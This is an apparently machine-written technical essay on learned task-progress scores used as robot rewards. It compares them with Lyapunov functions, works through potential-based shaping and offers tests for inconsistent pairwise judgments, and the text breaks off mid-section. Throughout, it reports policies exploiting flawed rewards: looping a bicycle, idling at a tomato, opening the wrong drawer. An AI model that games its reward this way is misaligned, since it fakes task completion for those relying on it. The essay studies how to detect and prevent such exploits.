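# Should Learned Task-Progress Scores Be Verified Like Lyapunov Functions?

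## Progress scores and Lyapunov functions

A progress estimator is a machine-learning model that takes in a robot's or software agent's situation, often as camera images and a written instruction, and outputs a number for how much of the task is done. Engineers increasingly use that number as a reward, the quantity a learning system is trained to increase. A Lyapunov function, which comes from the study of stability, is zero at a goal, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step as a system moves towards that goal. A progress score should rise as the task nears its end, so it resembles a Lyapunov function turned upside down. Control engineers have methods for proving that a function falls everywhere in a stated region, while builders of progress estimators mostly check theirs against recorded examples.

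### A robot and a drawer

Suppose a robot arm is instructed to open the middle drawer of a chest. The *state* is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, such as the angles and speeds of the joints, how far each drawer is open, and whether the fingers are holding a handle. The robot does not have direct access to the full state, only to *observations*. These are typically camera images, which can miss important details, for example when the forearm hides the handle. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the robot uses to choose its next action.

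In reinforcement learning, the policy improves by trial and error. It receives a *reward* r_t at each step t, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected total. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of that total, the sum of γ^t · r_t over all steps, where the *discount factor* γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 received a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37, so a policy does better by opening the drawer sooner.

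The obvious reward is 1 when the middle drawer is open and 0 otherwise. But an untrained policy hardly ever opens the drawer, and the algorithm can't learn from a long run of zeros. *Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this problem for software agents trained with a common method that compares several attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds one time in twenty, 66% of groups of eight attempts contain no success and contribute nothing to training. If it succeeds one time in a hundred, the share is 92%. A progress score distinguishes between failures by ranking an attempt that grasped the handle above one that missed it.

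Lee and colleagues trained a vision-language model (a network that takes in both images and text) to predict either success or a degree of progress from video, then used its predictions as rewards to train policies on three simulated manipulation tasks. The progress rewards did nearly as well as the simulator's own success signal, while the learned success reward did significantly worse.

### What goes in and what comes out

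The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) sorts progress estimators by their inputs and outputs. The simplest estimators take one image and the instruction. They are fast, but images that look alike can belong to different stages of a task, such as the first and second picks when a robot has to pick up several objects in turn. Other estimators take the video of the attempt so far, the whole recording afterwards, or a pair of observations to compare. In a simulator, an estimator can read the positions of objects directly. A sentence usually specifies the goal, though a picture of the finished state, a demonstration or code can also do so.

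The most common output is a score Φ(s) for a state s, which here ranges from 0 to 1. For example, Φ might be 0.4 when the hand is on the handle and 0.7 when the drawer is half out.

A pairwise progress model outputs the change in progress between two states without scoring either one alone. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains such a model on before-and-after images, along with images of the start and the goal. It measures a step forward as a fraction of the distance still to go, so moving from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.5. It measures a step back as a fraction of the distance already covered, so slipping from 0.6 to 0.3 counts as −0.5. To get total progress from such a model, one has to accumulate its outputs, and their errors accumulate too.

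Some models output only a ranking of clips or attempts by progress. Ranking is often easier than scoring for both people and models, but a training algorithm needs numbers, so the developer must still convert the rankings into a reward.

The remaining form is a program, written by a language model or an engineer, that computes progress from quantities such as the drawer's opening in millimetres. Hu and colleagues' score for software agents is one example. They generate each task backwards from a complete hidden answer, break the work into checkable pieces, and compute Φ as a weighted sum over the pieces, with no credit for a piece beyond what its prerequisites have earned. Such a score is only as good as the variables it can read, and quantities like the drawer's opening are not directly available on a real robot.

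### Labels from the clock

Training an estimator requires examples labelled with the correct progress score. People can supply these labels by drawing progress curves over a video or marking the frames where a subtask ends, but this is slow. According to Zhang and colleagues, the most common automatic method uses time, counting later frames in a recording of a successful demonstration as further along. Tan and colleagues use a version of this method. They sample states s_0 to s_M from an expert recording, spread evenly over subtasks that people have marked, and set Φ(s_i) = i/M, so if M is 100, s_30 gets 0.3. They built 35 million training samples this way from about 3,400 hours of video.

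Time-based labels keep rising even when a task loses progress. *UR-VC* (2026), which proposes a correction for these labels, describes a robot whose grasp on a cloth slips and puts wrinkles back in. The time label rises while the cloth gets visibly worse. After correction, 13.4% of frames in the main evaluation set showed a loss of progress over the next 1.7 seconds or so, even though the corrected score still had a correlation of 0.98 with elapsed time. Elapsed time is therefore a good guide to progress over a whole recording but a poor one from second to second, which is the timescale that matters for a step-by-step reward. Demonstrators also hesitate and overshoot, and *Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (2026) points out that a later frame can then be physically further from success than an earlier one.

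Estimators trained only on expert recordings have a related bias. Their training data contains little except successes, and according to *Yuheng* (2026) they overestimate progress when an attempt stalls or goes backwards. Developers try to correct this by creating examples of failure from successful recordings. Lee and colleagues cut successful videos short, and they also pair a video with an instruction it does not fulfil, so that the same footage gets a low label.

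Zhang and colleagues list several uses for progress scores besides reward: monitoring a robot while it works, choosing the best of several attempts, filtering training data, planning, and recovering from failure.

### A ball in a bowl

A ball released near the rim of a bowl rolls back and forth until it comes to rest at the lowest point. Although its exact path is hard to predict, it is easy to predict where it will stop, because friction keeps draining its energy, which is lowest when the ball rests at the bottom.

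Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, makes the argument exact for a pendulum with friction. The pendulum's total energy changes at a rate of −b times the square of its angular speed, where b is the strength of the friction. A square is never negative, so the energy never rises. The energy holds level for an instant at the top of each swing, where the speed is zero, but the pendulum cannot stay there, so it continues to lose energy and settles. This argument does not require solving for the pendulum's motion.

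A Lyapunov function carries this reasoning over to systems that have no energy in the physical sense. It is any function V of the state that meets three conditions in some region around a goal state s*, given the way the system moves:

- V is zero at the goal: V(s*) = 0.
- V is positive at every other state of the region: V(s) > 0 for s ≠ s*.
- V falls at every step taken from a state short of the goal: V(s_{t+1}) < V(s_t).

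Tedrake states the third condition for continuous time, so it requires the rate of change of V to be negative. The version above suits a robot that acts in discrete steps.

The ball's height is zero at the bottom and positive elsewhere, but it fails as a Lyapunov function because it rises each time the ball climbs the far side, which is a normal part of the ball's motion. Energy avoids this problem because it includes the ball's speed as well as its height.

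The region where a Lyapunov function decreases also matters. Tedrake gives the example of a system with one variable, x, that changes at the rate −x + x³. For V = ½x², the rate of change of V is −x² + x⁴, which is negative when x is between −1 and 1, except at zero. If x starts at 0.9, it settles at zero, but if it starts at 1.1, it grows without bound. The set of starting states from which a system is guaranteed to reach the goal is called its region of attraction, and a Lyapunov function can prove that a given set lies inside it.

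### Turning the score upside down

Let V = 1 − Φ. Then V is zero where Φ is 1, positive where Φ is below 1, and falls whenever Φ rises. The three conditions therefore require a progress score to equal 1 when the task is done, stay below 1 otherwise, and rise at every step of a policy that is completing the task.

Hu and colleagues already enforce something close to this. In their tasks, Φ reaches 1 exactly when the work passes a separate pass-or-fail checker, and they include a task in the training set only if Φ rises steadily to 1 along a reference solution. This test checks Φ along one path through each task, whereas a Lyapunov condition must hold at every state in the region.

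A Lyapunov function of this kind applies to one system under one policy, but a progress score has to work for any policy, including a bad one that pushes the drawer shut. Φ should fall under that policy, so it would be wrong to require that Φ always rises, and finding the right requirement takes some care.

### Three ways to go wrong

A progress score can fall while the robot is doing the task correctly. For example, the robot grips the middle handle and pulls, its forearm comes between the camera and the drawer, and Φ drops from 0.6 to 0.4 even though the drawer is sliding open. Lee and colleagues found a related error in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for robotics, which gave 2 out of 5 to a video in which the robot pulled a drawer open. That score covered the whole episode, but if a model gives a half-open drawer a 3 and an open drawer a 2, its score must fall somewhere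 in between.

Many drops in Φ are correct, such as when the fingers slip and the drawer rolls back. *Event2Reward* (2026) requires Φ to fall in such cases, because otherwise the reward function would reward actions that lose ground. Retries are harder to classify. *ProgressFlip* (2026) describes an expert who has to grasp a bowl again while stacking. The model's estimate of relative progress dips but stays above zero, which still counts as forward movement. A negative estimate could be argued either way, because letting go of a bowl looks like a setback in the image but may advance the plan.

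Even if the score is accurate, a reward based on it can encourage loops or waiting. Suppose the robot receives a reward of Φ at every step and the episode ends once the drawer is fully open. A policy that stops at nine tenths and holds still may receive 0.9 per step until time runs out, while finishing would end the rewards. Or suppose the robot receives a bonus whenever Φ goes up and no penalty when Φ goes down. Then it can keep collecting bonuses by opening and closing the drawer until the episode ends.

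Designers have encountered both versions. In *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid robot changes a light bulb, the robot does not receive a reward at each step for a seated bulb, since it could then accumulate reward by waiting for time to run out. *APEX* (2026), on humanoids that climb onto high platforms, rewards only an advance beyond the best position so far, because rewarding improvement over the previous step would encourage the robot to rock back and forth. The usual remedy is potential-based shaping, which rewards the discounted change in Φ and so also penalizes decreases in Φ.

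Finally, a score can be high when the task is not done. For example, Φ might rise to 0.95 when the robot opens the upper drawer instead of the middle one. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) observed this with Robometer, a widely trained robot reward model, which scored opening the upper drawer as highly as opening the middle one. They call this a *wrong-object failure*, in which the robot performs the requested action on an object that the instruction did not name. Lee and colleagues show a cruder error, in which Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to an arm that had collapsed beside a closed drawer. *RARM* (2026) describes the general pattern as high reward for states that look plausible but are physically incorrect.

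These faults require different tests. Finding a reversal requires the scores along behaviour known to be good. One can find a loop that earns reward by adding up the reward over a path that returns to its start, without knowing which drawer was the right one, and can check for waiting by comparing the reward for standing still with the reward for finishing. Neither of these two reward tests detects the error of opening the upper drawer, because Φ can rise smoothly as that drawer opens, with no loop or pause. Detecting that error requires knowing which drawer the instruction named.

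### Before the policy finds them

A progress score that is wrong in a few regions may still be good enough for sorting recordings. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, explains why a training reward has to meet a higher standard. When a score filters demonstrations or ranks finished policies, the candidates come from a process that had no access to the score, and errors tend to average out. Training searches for high scores, so it moves the policy towards whatever region the score overrates, and one rare region can be enough to spoil the reward. Wan and colleagues found little robotics research on how far a policy can optimise against a learned score before the score stops tracking the task.

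The damage may also go unnoticed after training. When Luo and colleagues trained a policy on Robometer's score for the drawer task, its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-object failures rose by 10.9 points in the same runs. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success at least as much and left wrong-object failures about the same. Robometer had also passed the usual accuracy check. It separated successes from failures well overall because most failures were weak attempts that any sensible score would rate low. Luo and colleagues could still predict the harm from the policy's behaviour before training, by comparing Robometer's scores for different kinds of outcome.

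Their audit tests sampled behaviour experimentally. Lyapunov verification would either prove that the conditions hold at every state in a region, including unsampled ones, or find a specific state where a condition fails. The questions are which Lyapunov conditions a progress score should meet, and whether proof methods could expose a reversal, a loop that accumulates reward or an overrated state before a policy learns to exploit it.

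## How a progress score becomes a reward that pays for loops or waiting

A progress score is assigned to a state and a reward to a step, so a designer has to choose a rule for converting one into the other. That choice has more effect on whether looping or waiting is rewarded than the quality of the score does. One rule makes idling earn more reward than finishing the task even when the score is accurate, while another leaves the best policy unchanged even when the score is badly wrong.

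### One drawer, four payment rules

Suppose the drawer starts in position A, mostly shut, with Φ = 0.2. In one step, the robot can move it to position B, mostly open, with Φ = 0.8. From B, one step can either return the drawer to A or open it fully, where Φ = 1 and the episode ends. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

The table compares three policies. The first alternates between A and B forever, the second goes to B and stays there, and the third goes to B and then finishes. Each entry is the policy's *return*, the discounted sum of its rewards, when the only reward is the one computed from Φ.

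| Reward for each step | Alternate for ever | Wait at B | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score itself: Φ(next) | 50.15 | 80.00 | 1.79 |
| Only its rises: Φ(next) − Φ(current) if positive, otherwise 0 | 30.15 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| The plain difference: Φ(next) − Φ(current) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Potential-based shaping: γΦ(next) − Φ(current) | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The entries for alternating give the total discounted reward from repeating a round trip forever. When the reward is the score itself, one round trip earns 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.998. Each later round trip counts for 0.99² = 0.9801 times the one before, so the total is 0.998 / (1 − 0.9801), or about 50.15. When only rises in the score earn a reward, a round trip earns 0.6 on the way out and nothing on the way back, so the total is 0.6 / 0.0199, or about 30.15.

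The last row assumes that Φ counts as zero after the episode ends, for reasons explained below. All three policies then have the same return. The main advantage of this reward is that, on its own, it gives the robot no reason to prefer any of them.

### Paying for the level, or only for the rises

If the robot's reward at every step is the score itself, finishing is by far the worst of the three policies. A designer could add a completion bonus, but at B it would have to exceed 79 to make finishing worth more than waiting. A time limit of 100 steps helps only a little, since waiting at B still earns about 51.

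*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, on robot locomotion, calls this rule direct reward shaping. The same rule also appears in rewards that nobody thinks of as progress scores. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write reward functions for small grid worlds in which an agent must, for example, fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One of the two common faults was "reward flooding", which their automatic check flags when the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%. That combination suggests that the agent is collecting bonuses without completing the task. They note that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes and late finishes.

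Agents trained with rewards written in a single attempt sometimes did worse than agents with no added reward. On an easy lava-avoidance task, success averaged 38% with the written reward and 64% without it, though results varied a lot between training runs. On a harder key-and-door task, however, a reward revised after short trial runs raised success from 2.3% with no added reward to 97.6%, so designers can't simply give up on intermediate rewards.

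A reward learned from sensible data can have the same fault. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used a grid world where an agent waters tomatoes by walking onto their squares. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. They trained a reward model on 1,800 simulated preferences between pairs of complete attempts. Many of these preferences favored the attempt that visited more tomato squares, and the model learned to reward the agent whenever it entered one. The policy trained on that reward stayed at a single tomato. Visiting tomatoes was associated with success in the training data, but the model rewarded being at a tomato instead of turning a dry tomato into a watered one.

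Rewarding an agent only when its progress score rises removes the incentive to wait but creates an incentive to loop. In the classic case, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), an agent had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a particular place. The agent received an added reward for progress towards the goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward repeatedly. Such a loop yields a net reward whenever the penalty for riding away from the goal is smaller than the reward for riding towards it.

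One fix is to give a reward only for a new best score, as the humanoid climbing work described earlier does. The alternating drawer policy would then earn 0.6 once and nothing afterwards. Wang and colleagues note that such one-time rewards stop reward from accumulating but can still change which behaviour is best. For example, if a robot can finish a job quickly without a certain tool, a large one-time bonus for picking up the tool may outweigh the delay of fetching it.

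### Why the plain difference pays for waiting

Using the plain difference in scores as the reward seems to solve both problems. The robot gains 0.6 for moving from A to B and loses 0.6 for moving back, so the cycle sum (the total reward on a path that returns to its starting state) is zero. The same holds for any loop and any score.

But training discounts later rewards. The gain of 0.6 counts in full, while the loss comes one step later and counts as only 0.594. Each round trip from A therefore nets 0.006, and the discounted total over endless trips is 0.30. Waiting at B nets 0.60, because the robot receives the gain and never takes the loss. A test that only summed undiscounted rewards around loops would miss this.

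Tan and colleagues derive the general result in their work on Robo-Dopamine. In the discounted sum of plain differences, the score Φ(s_t) of each state after the first appears twice. The step that arrives at the state adds γ^(t−1)·Φ(s_t), and the step that leaves it subtracts γ^t·Φ(s_t). What remains is (1 − γ)·γ^(t−1)·Φ(s_t), so for behaviour that never ends the return is

−Φ(s_0) + (1 − γ) · [Φ(s_1) + γΦ(s_2) + γ²Φ(s_3) + …].

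The first term depends only on where the robot starts. The bracketed term is the return when the score itself is the reward, which is 50.15 for alternating and 80 for waiting. Multiplying these returns by 0.01 and subtracting 0.2 gives 0.30 and 0.60, as in the table. So among behaviours that never end, rewarding the plain difference ranks policies exactly as rewarding the score does.

In the table, finishing the task earns 0.80 and waiting only 0.60. The reward therefore does not always encourage a robot to reach a high score and stay there instead of finishing, contrary to what Tan and colleagues conclude. When an episode ends, no later step subtracts anything, so the final score counts in full, as if the robot had held it forever. If finishing is certain and brings the score to 1, it is still the best policy.

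A progress reward can favor waiting when finishing is risky. Suppose a robot holds a part just above its slot, in a safe state with Φ = 0.9. If it tries to insert the part, it succeeds 80% of the time and Φ rises to 1. Otherwise it ruins the part permanently and Φ falls to 0. If the plain difference in Φ is the only reward, trying earns an average reward of 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.10, while waiting earns 0. The best policy is therefore to hold the part above the slot forever, even though the designer wanted the task finished.

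This result depends on how far a failed attempt lowers the score. If a failure left the score at 0.5, trying and waiting would be equally good, and above 0.5 trying would be better. A separate reward of 1 for completing the task would also make trying the better choice, because it would then be worth 0.70. The plain difference is therefore most dangerous when it is the whole reward and when failures lose a lot of progress and are hard to undo, as is often the case in assembly work.

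### The shaping theorem

Potential-based shaping removes this fault by multiplying the next state's score by the discount factor before subtracting the current one. The name comes from treating Φ as a *potential*, by analogy with height or energy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved the theorem behind it for Markov decision processes, the standard model in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Take any such process with a reward R, and let Φ be any function of the state. If the reward for each step becomes

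R + γΦ(next) − Φ(current),

then the policies that were best under R are still best, and no others become best.

The proof rests on a sum in which nearly everything cancels. The added rewards over T steps, with discounting, are

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s_1) and the second subtracts it, the second adds γ²Φ(s_2) and the third subtracts it, and so on. This is a telescoping sum, so everything cancels except γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). If the episode never ends, the first term goes to zero and the total is −Φ(s_0), whatever the robot does. In the drawer example, the total is −0.2 for every policy.

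The robot still receives different rewards at different moments. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 0.592, moving back gives −0.602, and holding still at B gives −0.008 per step. The plain difference has no such penalty for waiting. Over an endless wait, these small penalties add up to exactly cancel the gain from reaching B. As Wiewiora (2003) explains in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, the shaping therefore gives no net benefit for any cycle through a sequence of states.

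The robot with the part above the slot now correctly chooses to try inserting it rather than wait. With a completion reward of 1, trying to insert the part earns −0.10 on average, while waiting earns −0.009 per step, or −0.90 in total. The gap of 0.80 equals the probability of success, and the completion reward would give the same gap without shaping.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a designer adds any reward that depends on the transition and does not have this form, there is some environment in which it makes a worse policy look best. So a designer who doesn't know in advance how the robot's actions affect the world has no general guarantee with any other form. Other forms can still work in some environments, as the plain difference does when finishing the drawer task is certain.

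### What the theorem requires

The guarantee is easy to lose in practice because it depends on details outside the score, such as how episodes end. If an episode stops after T steps, the sum still contains γ^T·Φ(s_T), which depends on the final state and therefore on the policy. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that shaping adds a state's potential to the reward at one step and subtracts it at the next. When there is no next step, the potential must be zero, or it stays in the robot's total reward. This applies to every state in which an episode can end, including failures and, in their account, the state where training cuts an episode off at a time limit.

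Suppose that pushing the drawer too hard triggers a safety stop that ends the episode, and that the designer leaves Φ at 0.8 in the stopped state. A robot at B that triggers the stop gets a return 0.79 higher than one that waits for ever, though neither has opened the drawer. If the robot's chance of finishing is low, triggering the stop may be its best option. Tan and colleagues' proof assumes that the episode runs for ever, so it does not cover an implementation that ends episodes without setting the potential to zero.

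The shaping must use the same discount factor as the training. If the shaping uses γ′ and training uses γ, each step adds an unwanted reward of (γ′ − γ)·Φ(next). Using the plain difference while training with 0.99 is the case where γ′ = 1, and smaller mismatches cause the same fault to a lesser degree. Tan and colleagues train with 0.99 in one of their simulated set-ups and 0.98 on real robots. Copying the shaping term unchanged from the first to the second would give a robot an extra 0.4 in total for going to B and waiting there.

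Finally, the original reward has to give the robot a reason to finish the task, as Müller and Kudenko stress. The shaping cannot do this because it gives every policy the same total. The robot must also receive the original reward when, and only when, the task is done, because the theorem preserves whatever policy that reward makes best, even a bad one.

None of the conditions requires Φ to be accurate. If the two scores in the drawer example were swapped, so that the mostly shut drawer got 0.8 and the mostly open one 0.2, every policy starting at A would receive −0.8 from the shaping. The intermediate scores cancel whatever their values, so they still cancel if the score drops when the robot's forearm hides the handle. They cancel even if the score changes during training, as Müller and Kudenko (2026) note in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*.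 The cancellation does require a score for each state, so that the number added on arrival is the number subtracted on departure. A pairwise progress model outputs only changes, which may not correspond to any single score.

If these conditions hold, a designer doesn't need a Lyapunov proof to rule out profitable loops or waiting. Such a proof would have to cover a large neural network at every state in some region, while the theorem already holds for any network. The designer can check the conditions by reading the training code and examining the completion reward.

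### What a bad score still costs

The theorem describes the best policy, but Wiewiora's result shows why training may take a very long time to find it. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms keep *Q-values*, estimates of the future reward from taking a given action in a given state. Wiewiora compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to its Q-values for every state s. Given the same experience, the two make identical updates, and they also behave identically under nearly all the usual ways of choosing actions.

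Shaping is therefore equivalent to giving the learner a first guess about how good each state is. If the guess is good, the learner heads towards the goal early; otherwise it goes elsewhere until experience corrects the error. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that an agent's search for a goal can take time exponential in the number of states and actions if its initial Q-values are too low, but only polynomial time if they are too high and the environment is deterministic. When the search takes exponential time, a guarantee about the eventual best policy may be of very little use to someone with a week of robot time.

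Even a perfect score can fail to help. Müller and Kudenko used the true optimal value of each state as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid, where an agent had to get from one corner to the opposite one. This gives every best move a shaped reward of exactly zero and every worse move a negative one, which should make the task easy. But with the same potential, the results depended on the initial Q-values. When they all started at 1 or at −1, the agent had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. Starting them at 0 worked quickly but left performance unstable for a long time, and starting them at 0.01 solved the problem.

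They also show that the discount factor makes shaping penalize small improvements. A step that raises the score by δ gets a negative reward whenever δ is less than Φ(current)·(1 − γ)/γ. At B, with γ = 0.99, this applies to any gain smaller than about 0.008. If the score rises evenly by 0.005 per step over a 200-step demonstration, every correct step after about the halfway point gets a negative shaping reward. Waiting gets a more negative one, so the best policy does not change, but a learner that has not yet tried waiting might learn to avoid the correct step. This problem is more likely when the score is updated many times a second than when it is updated every few seconds.

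Müller and Kudenko (2026) rely on the theorem's tolerance for errors in the score. A small vision-language model compares pairs of images and picks the one closer to the goal, and a second network learns a score from those choices. An earlier method used such a score directly as the reward, so errors in the comparisons could change what the robot learned to do. Müller and Kudenko instead use the score as a potential, alongside a separate reward of 1 for reaching the goal. They set the potential to zero when an episode ends and cap it at 0.9 elsewhere, so the step into the goal always earns at least 0.1 after shaping. In two sets of simulated manipulation tasks, the method sped up learning even though the small model's comparisons were less accurate than a large model's would have been. Errors in the comparisons reduced the speedup, as the theory predicts.

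### The theorem on real robots

Tan and colleagues have the most direct evidence about what happens without the correct form, policy-invariant shaping. Their full method averaged 85.0% success on three real-world tasks. When they removed the shaping, success fell to 41.3%, and they report that the robot learned to reach "good-enough" states and then stagnated. The drop was about twice as large as the drop from removing any other component, including the adaptation of the progress model to the new task.

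The stagnation matches the derivation, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the missing γ. Tan and colleagues say only that they removed the shaping method, not whether the robot still received a separate completion reward. By the arithmetic above, a completion reward of 1 should have made finishing worthwhile even with the plain difference. So either the difference was the whole reward, or something else, such as errors in the score, contributed to the fall.

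Another of their comparisons fits the theorem well, because shaping sped up learning but barely changed the final result. Across ten simulated tasks, training ended at 81.0% success with the shaped reward and 79.9% with only a sparse completion reward. The shaped version reached four-fifths of its final success rate after 395 attempts, compared with 560 for the sparse one. On eight real-world tasks, the final rates were much further apart, at 95.2% with shaping and 68.0% without. That gap could still be a difference in speed, since real robots can make far fewer attempts before training has to stop.

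But their system does not fully meet the theorem's conditions. A real robot has no simulator to detect when a task is complete, and Tan and colleagues wanted training to run without a person watching, so their system treats a task as complete and gives the completion reward of 1 when estimated progress reaches 0.95. Shaping still preserves the best policy under the completion reward, but that reward now comes from the same learned score, so any state the model wrongly scores at 0.95 or above counts as success. For example, if the instruction named the middle drawer but the model gives an open upper drawer a score of 0.95, opening the upper drawer becomes a best policy, and the theorem guarantees that shaping will not change that.

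It is hard to tell from their results how often this would happen. They collected 180 real-world attempts at three tasks, split equally among successes, partial successes and failures, and classified them with a related rule. That rule requires a final score above 0.8 and a high average over the last third of the attempt. The model classified 167 attempts correctly. Some of the 13 errors may have confused partial success with failure, which would not trigger a completion reward. But these were recorded attempts, and a policy trained to maximize the reward could produce wrongly rewarded attempts more often.

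Tan and colleagues recognise the danger and offer an optional safeguard. The model estimates progress both forward from an image of the start and backward from an image of the goal. The estimates tend to diverge in unfamiliar scenes, and when they do, the system gives the new score little weight and stays close to the previous one. This should catch many accidental high scores, but not errors that both estimates share. Removing the remaining risk requires either a completion signal that does not depend on Φ or assurance that Φ stays below 0.95 wherever the task is unfinished. No rule for rewarding changes in Φ can provide that assurance, because it concerns the level of Φ.

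## Testing whether pairwise progress judgments add up to one score

Potential-based shaping needs a score for each state, but a pairwise progress model only compares states, and its outputs can be inconsistent. For example, it might give +0.3 for pulling a drawer half open and −0.1 for pushing it shut again. An agent rewarded with these outputs would gain 0.2 from the round trip, even though the drawer ends where it started. An engineer can test for such inconsistencies before training the agent, without knowing the correct progress of any state.

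### Two tests

Let d(x, y) be the model's output for a move from state x to state y. If the outputs come from a single score Φ, with d(x, y) = Φ(y) − Φ(x), then swapping the two states must flip the sign, so d(y, x) = −d(x, y). The outputs around any loop of states must also sum to zero, because the score returns to its starting value.

The converse also holds. *ViStep-RL* (2026), on training visual agents for long tasks, proves that a reward computed from two successive progress scores sums to zero around every loop if and only if it is a difference in some single function of the score. The argument also works for pairs of states. Let Φ(x) = d(r, x) for a fixed reference state r. If the loop from r to x and back sums to zero, then d(x, r) = −Φ(x). If the loop from r to x to y and back to r also sums to zero, then Φ(x) + d(x, y) − Φ(y) = 0, so d(x, y) = Φ(y) − Φ(x).

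Checking the two-step and three-step loops through one reference state is enough to tell whether a single score fits all the pairwise judgments, so longer loops don't need to be tested. With 100 recorded states, covering every ordered pair takes 9,900 model calls.

In *PRM-as-a-Judge*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) call for a related property, macro-consistency, which means that progress over a stretch of a recording equals the sum of progress over its parts. They note that models that score each pair independently do not guarantee this. But their definition covers only stretches played forwards, so a model could satisfy it and still undercount every reversal.

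A model that outputs 0 for every pair passes all these tests. Ji and colleagues therefore also require sensitivity to small physical changes, and built a benchmark of 1,800 pairs to measure it. For each pair, the model must predict whether the second state is ahead of or behind the first. Robo-Dopamine was right on 83% of pairs, and VLAC, another pairwise model, on 71%. But the benchmark checks only the sign, so a model that gave +0.3 for opening the drawer and −0.1 for closing it would get both right.

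### The part that no score can explain

Suppose a model outputs +0.3 for going from A to B, +0.3 from B to C, and −0.4 from C back to A. Each sign may be correct, but the outputs sum to 0.2, and changes in a single score must sum to 0 around a loop, so no single score can produce them. With Φ(A) set to 0, the least-squares score Φ has Φ(B) = 0.233 and Φ(C) = 0.467.

| Step | Model's output | Change in best score | Remainder |
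|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | +0.300 | +0.233 | +0.067 |
| B to C | +0.300 | +0.233 | +0.067 |
| C to A | −0.400 | −0.467 | +0.067 |
| Whole loop | +0.200 | 0 | +0.200 |

The remainder makes up only 4% of the sum of squared outputs, so it would barely affect a measure of average accuracy. But it has the same sign at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that starts at A and circles forever collects a total of 6.9, far more than a completion reward of 1.

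This split into a score part and a circulating part is a *Hodge decomposition*. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) extend it to discounted rewards in *Calculus on MDPs*. They treat the shaping term γΦ(next) − Φ(current) as the gradient of a potential Φ. They prove that any reward function on a finite set of states and transitions is the sum of a shaping term and a unique remainder with zero divergence. Zero divergence means that the total reward on transitions out of each state equals γ times the total reward on transitions into it. The remainder has the smallest sum of squares of all the rewards that differ from the original only by shaping.

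The remainder is also the part that can do harm. Jenner and colleagues strengthen the converse of the shaping theorem by showing that any added reward other than shaping changes the best policies in some environment with the same possible transitions, provided the agent might be able to choose between those transitions.

However, the undiscounted split is the right one for testing a pairwise model. With γ = 0.99, the discounted split leaves no remainder on the triangle alone, because scores of −6.90, −6.67 and −6.43 reproduce the three outputs exactly. An agent that can only go round the triangle has no decision for the reward to distort. A remainder appears once the agent can also stand still for a reward of 0.

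### Searching recordings for profitable loops

Many inconsistencies are harmless because the robot can't perform the loop or would lose reward by repeating it. To find the dangerous ones, an engineer can build a graph with a node for each recorded state and an arrow for each move the robot can make, labeled with the model's output for that move. The Bellman-Ford algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, can then search for a loop whose outputs have a positive sum.

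The algorithm gives every state a label of 0 and goes through the arrows repeatedly. Whenever the label at an arrow's start plus the arrow's change exceeds the label at its end, the algorithm raises the end label to that total. On the triangle, the first pass gives B a label of 0.3, C 0.6 and A 0.2, and every later pass raises all three by another 0.2. If there are n states and no profitable loop, the labels stop rising after at most n − 1 passes. A rise on pass n therefore proves that there is a profitable loop, which can be found by tracing back through the arrows that last raised each label.

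If the labels stop rising, no loop in the graph has a positive total change, whatever its length and whether or not anyone tested it. This is because the change on each arrow is at most the difference between the labels at its two ends, and those differences sum to zero around any loop.

A large graph will almost always contain some loop with a small net gain, if only from rounding. Robo-Dopamine's model, for instance, outputs whole percentages. A related algorithm finds the *maximum mean cycle*, the loop with the highest average gain per step, which helps to separate serious loops from trivial ones. With γ = 0.99, an average gain of 0.01 per step adds up to a discounted total of about 1 over an endless run, as much as a typical completion reward.

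The search covers only recorded states and moves, which is a serious limitation. Successful demonstrations contain few of the slips and reversals needed to form a loop with net positive progress. A policy in training will also reach states that no demonstrator visited.

States that look alike but belong to different stages of a task cause a different problem. Tan and colleagues give the example of scrubbing a test tube, which takes several strokes. After each stroke the brush is back where it started, so a graph built from images would show a loop with a net gain in progress. The judgments would look inconsistent even though the tube is getting cleaner. Conversely, if the lighting changes, the graph may treat one physical state as two and miss a real loop.

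### Correct outputs that fail the tests

Both tests assume that the model outputs plain differences in progress. Robo-Dopamine and VLAC don't, because their training labels scale each change.

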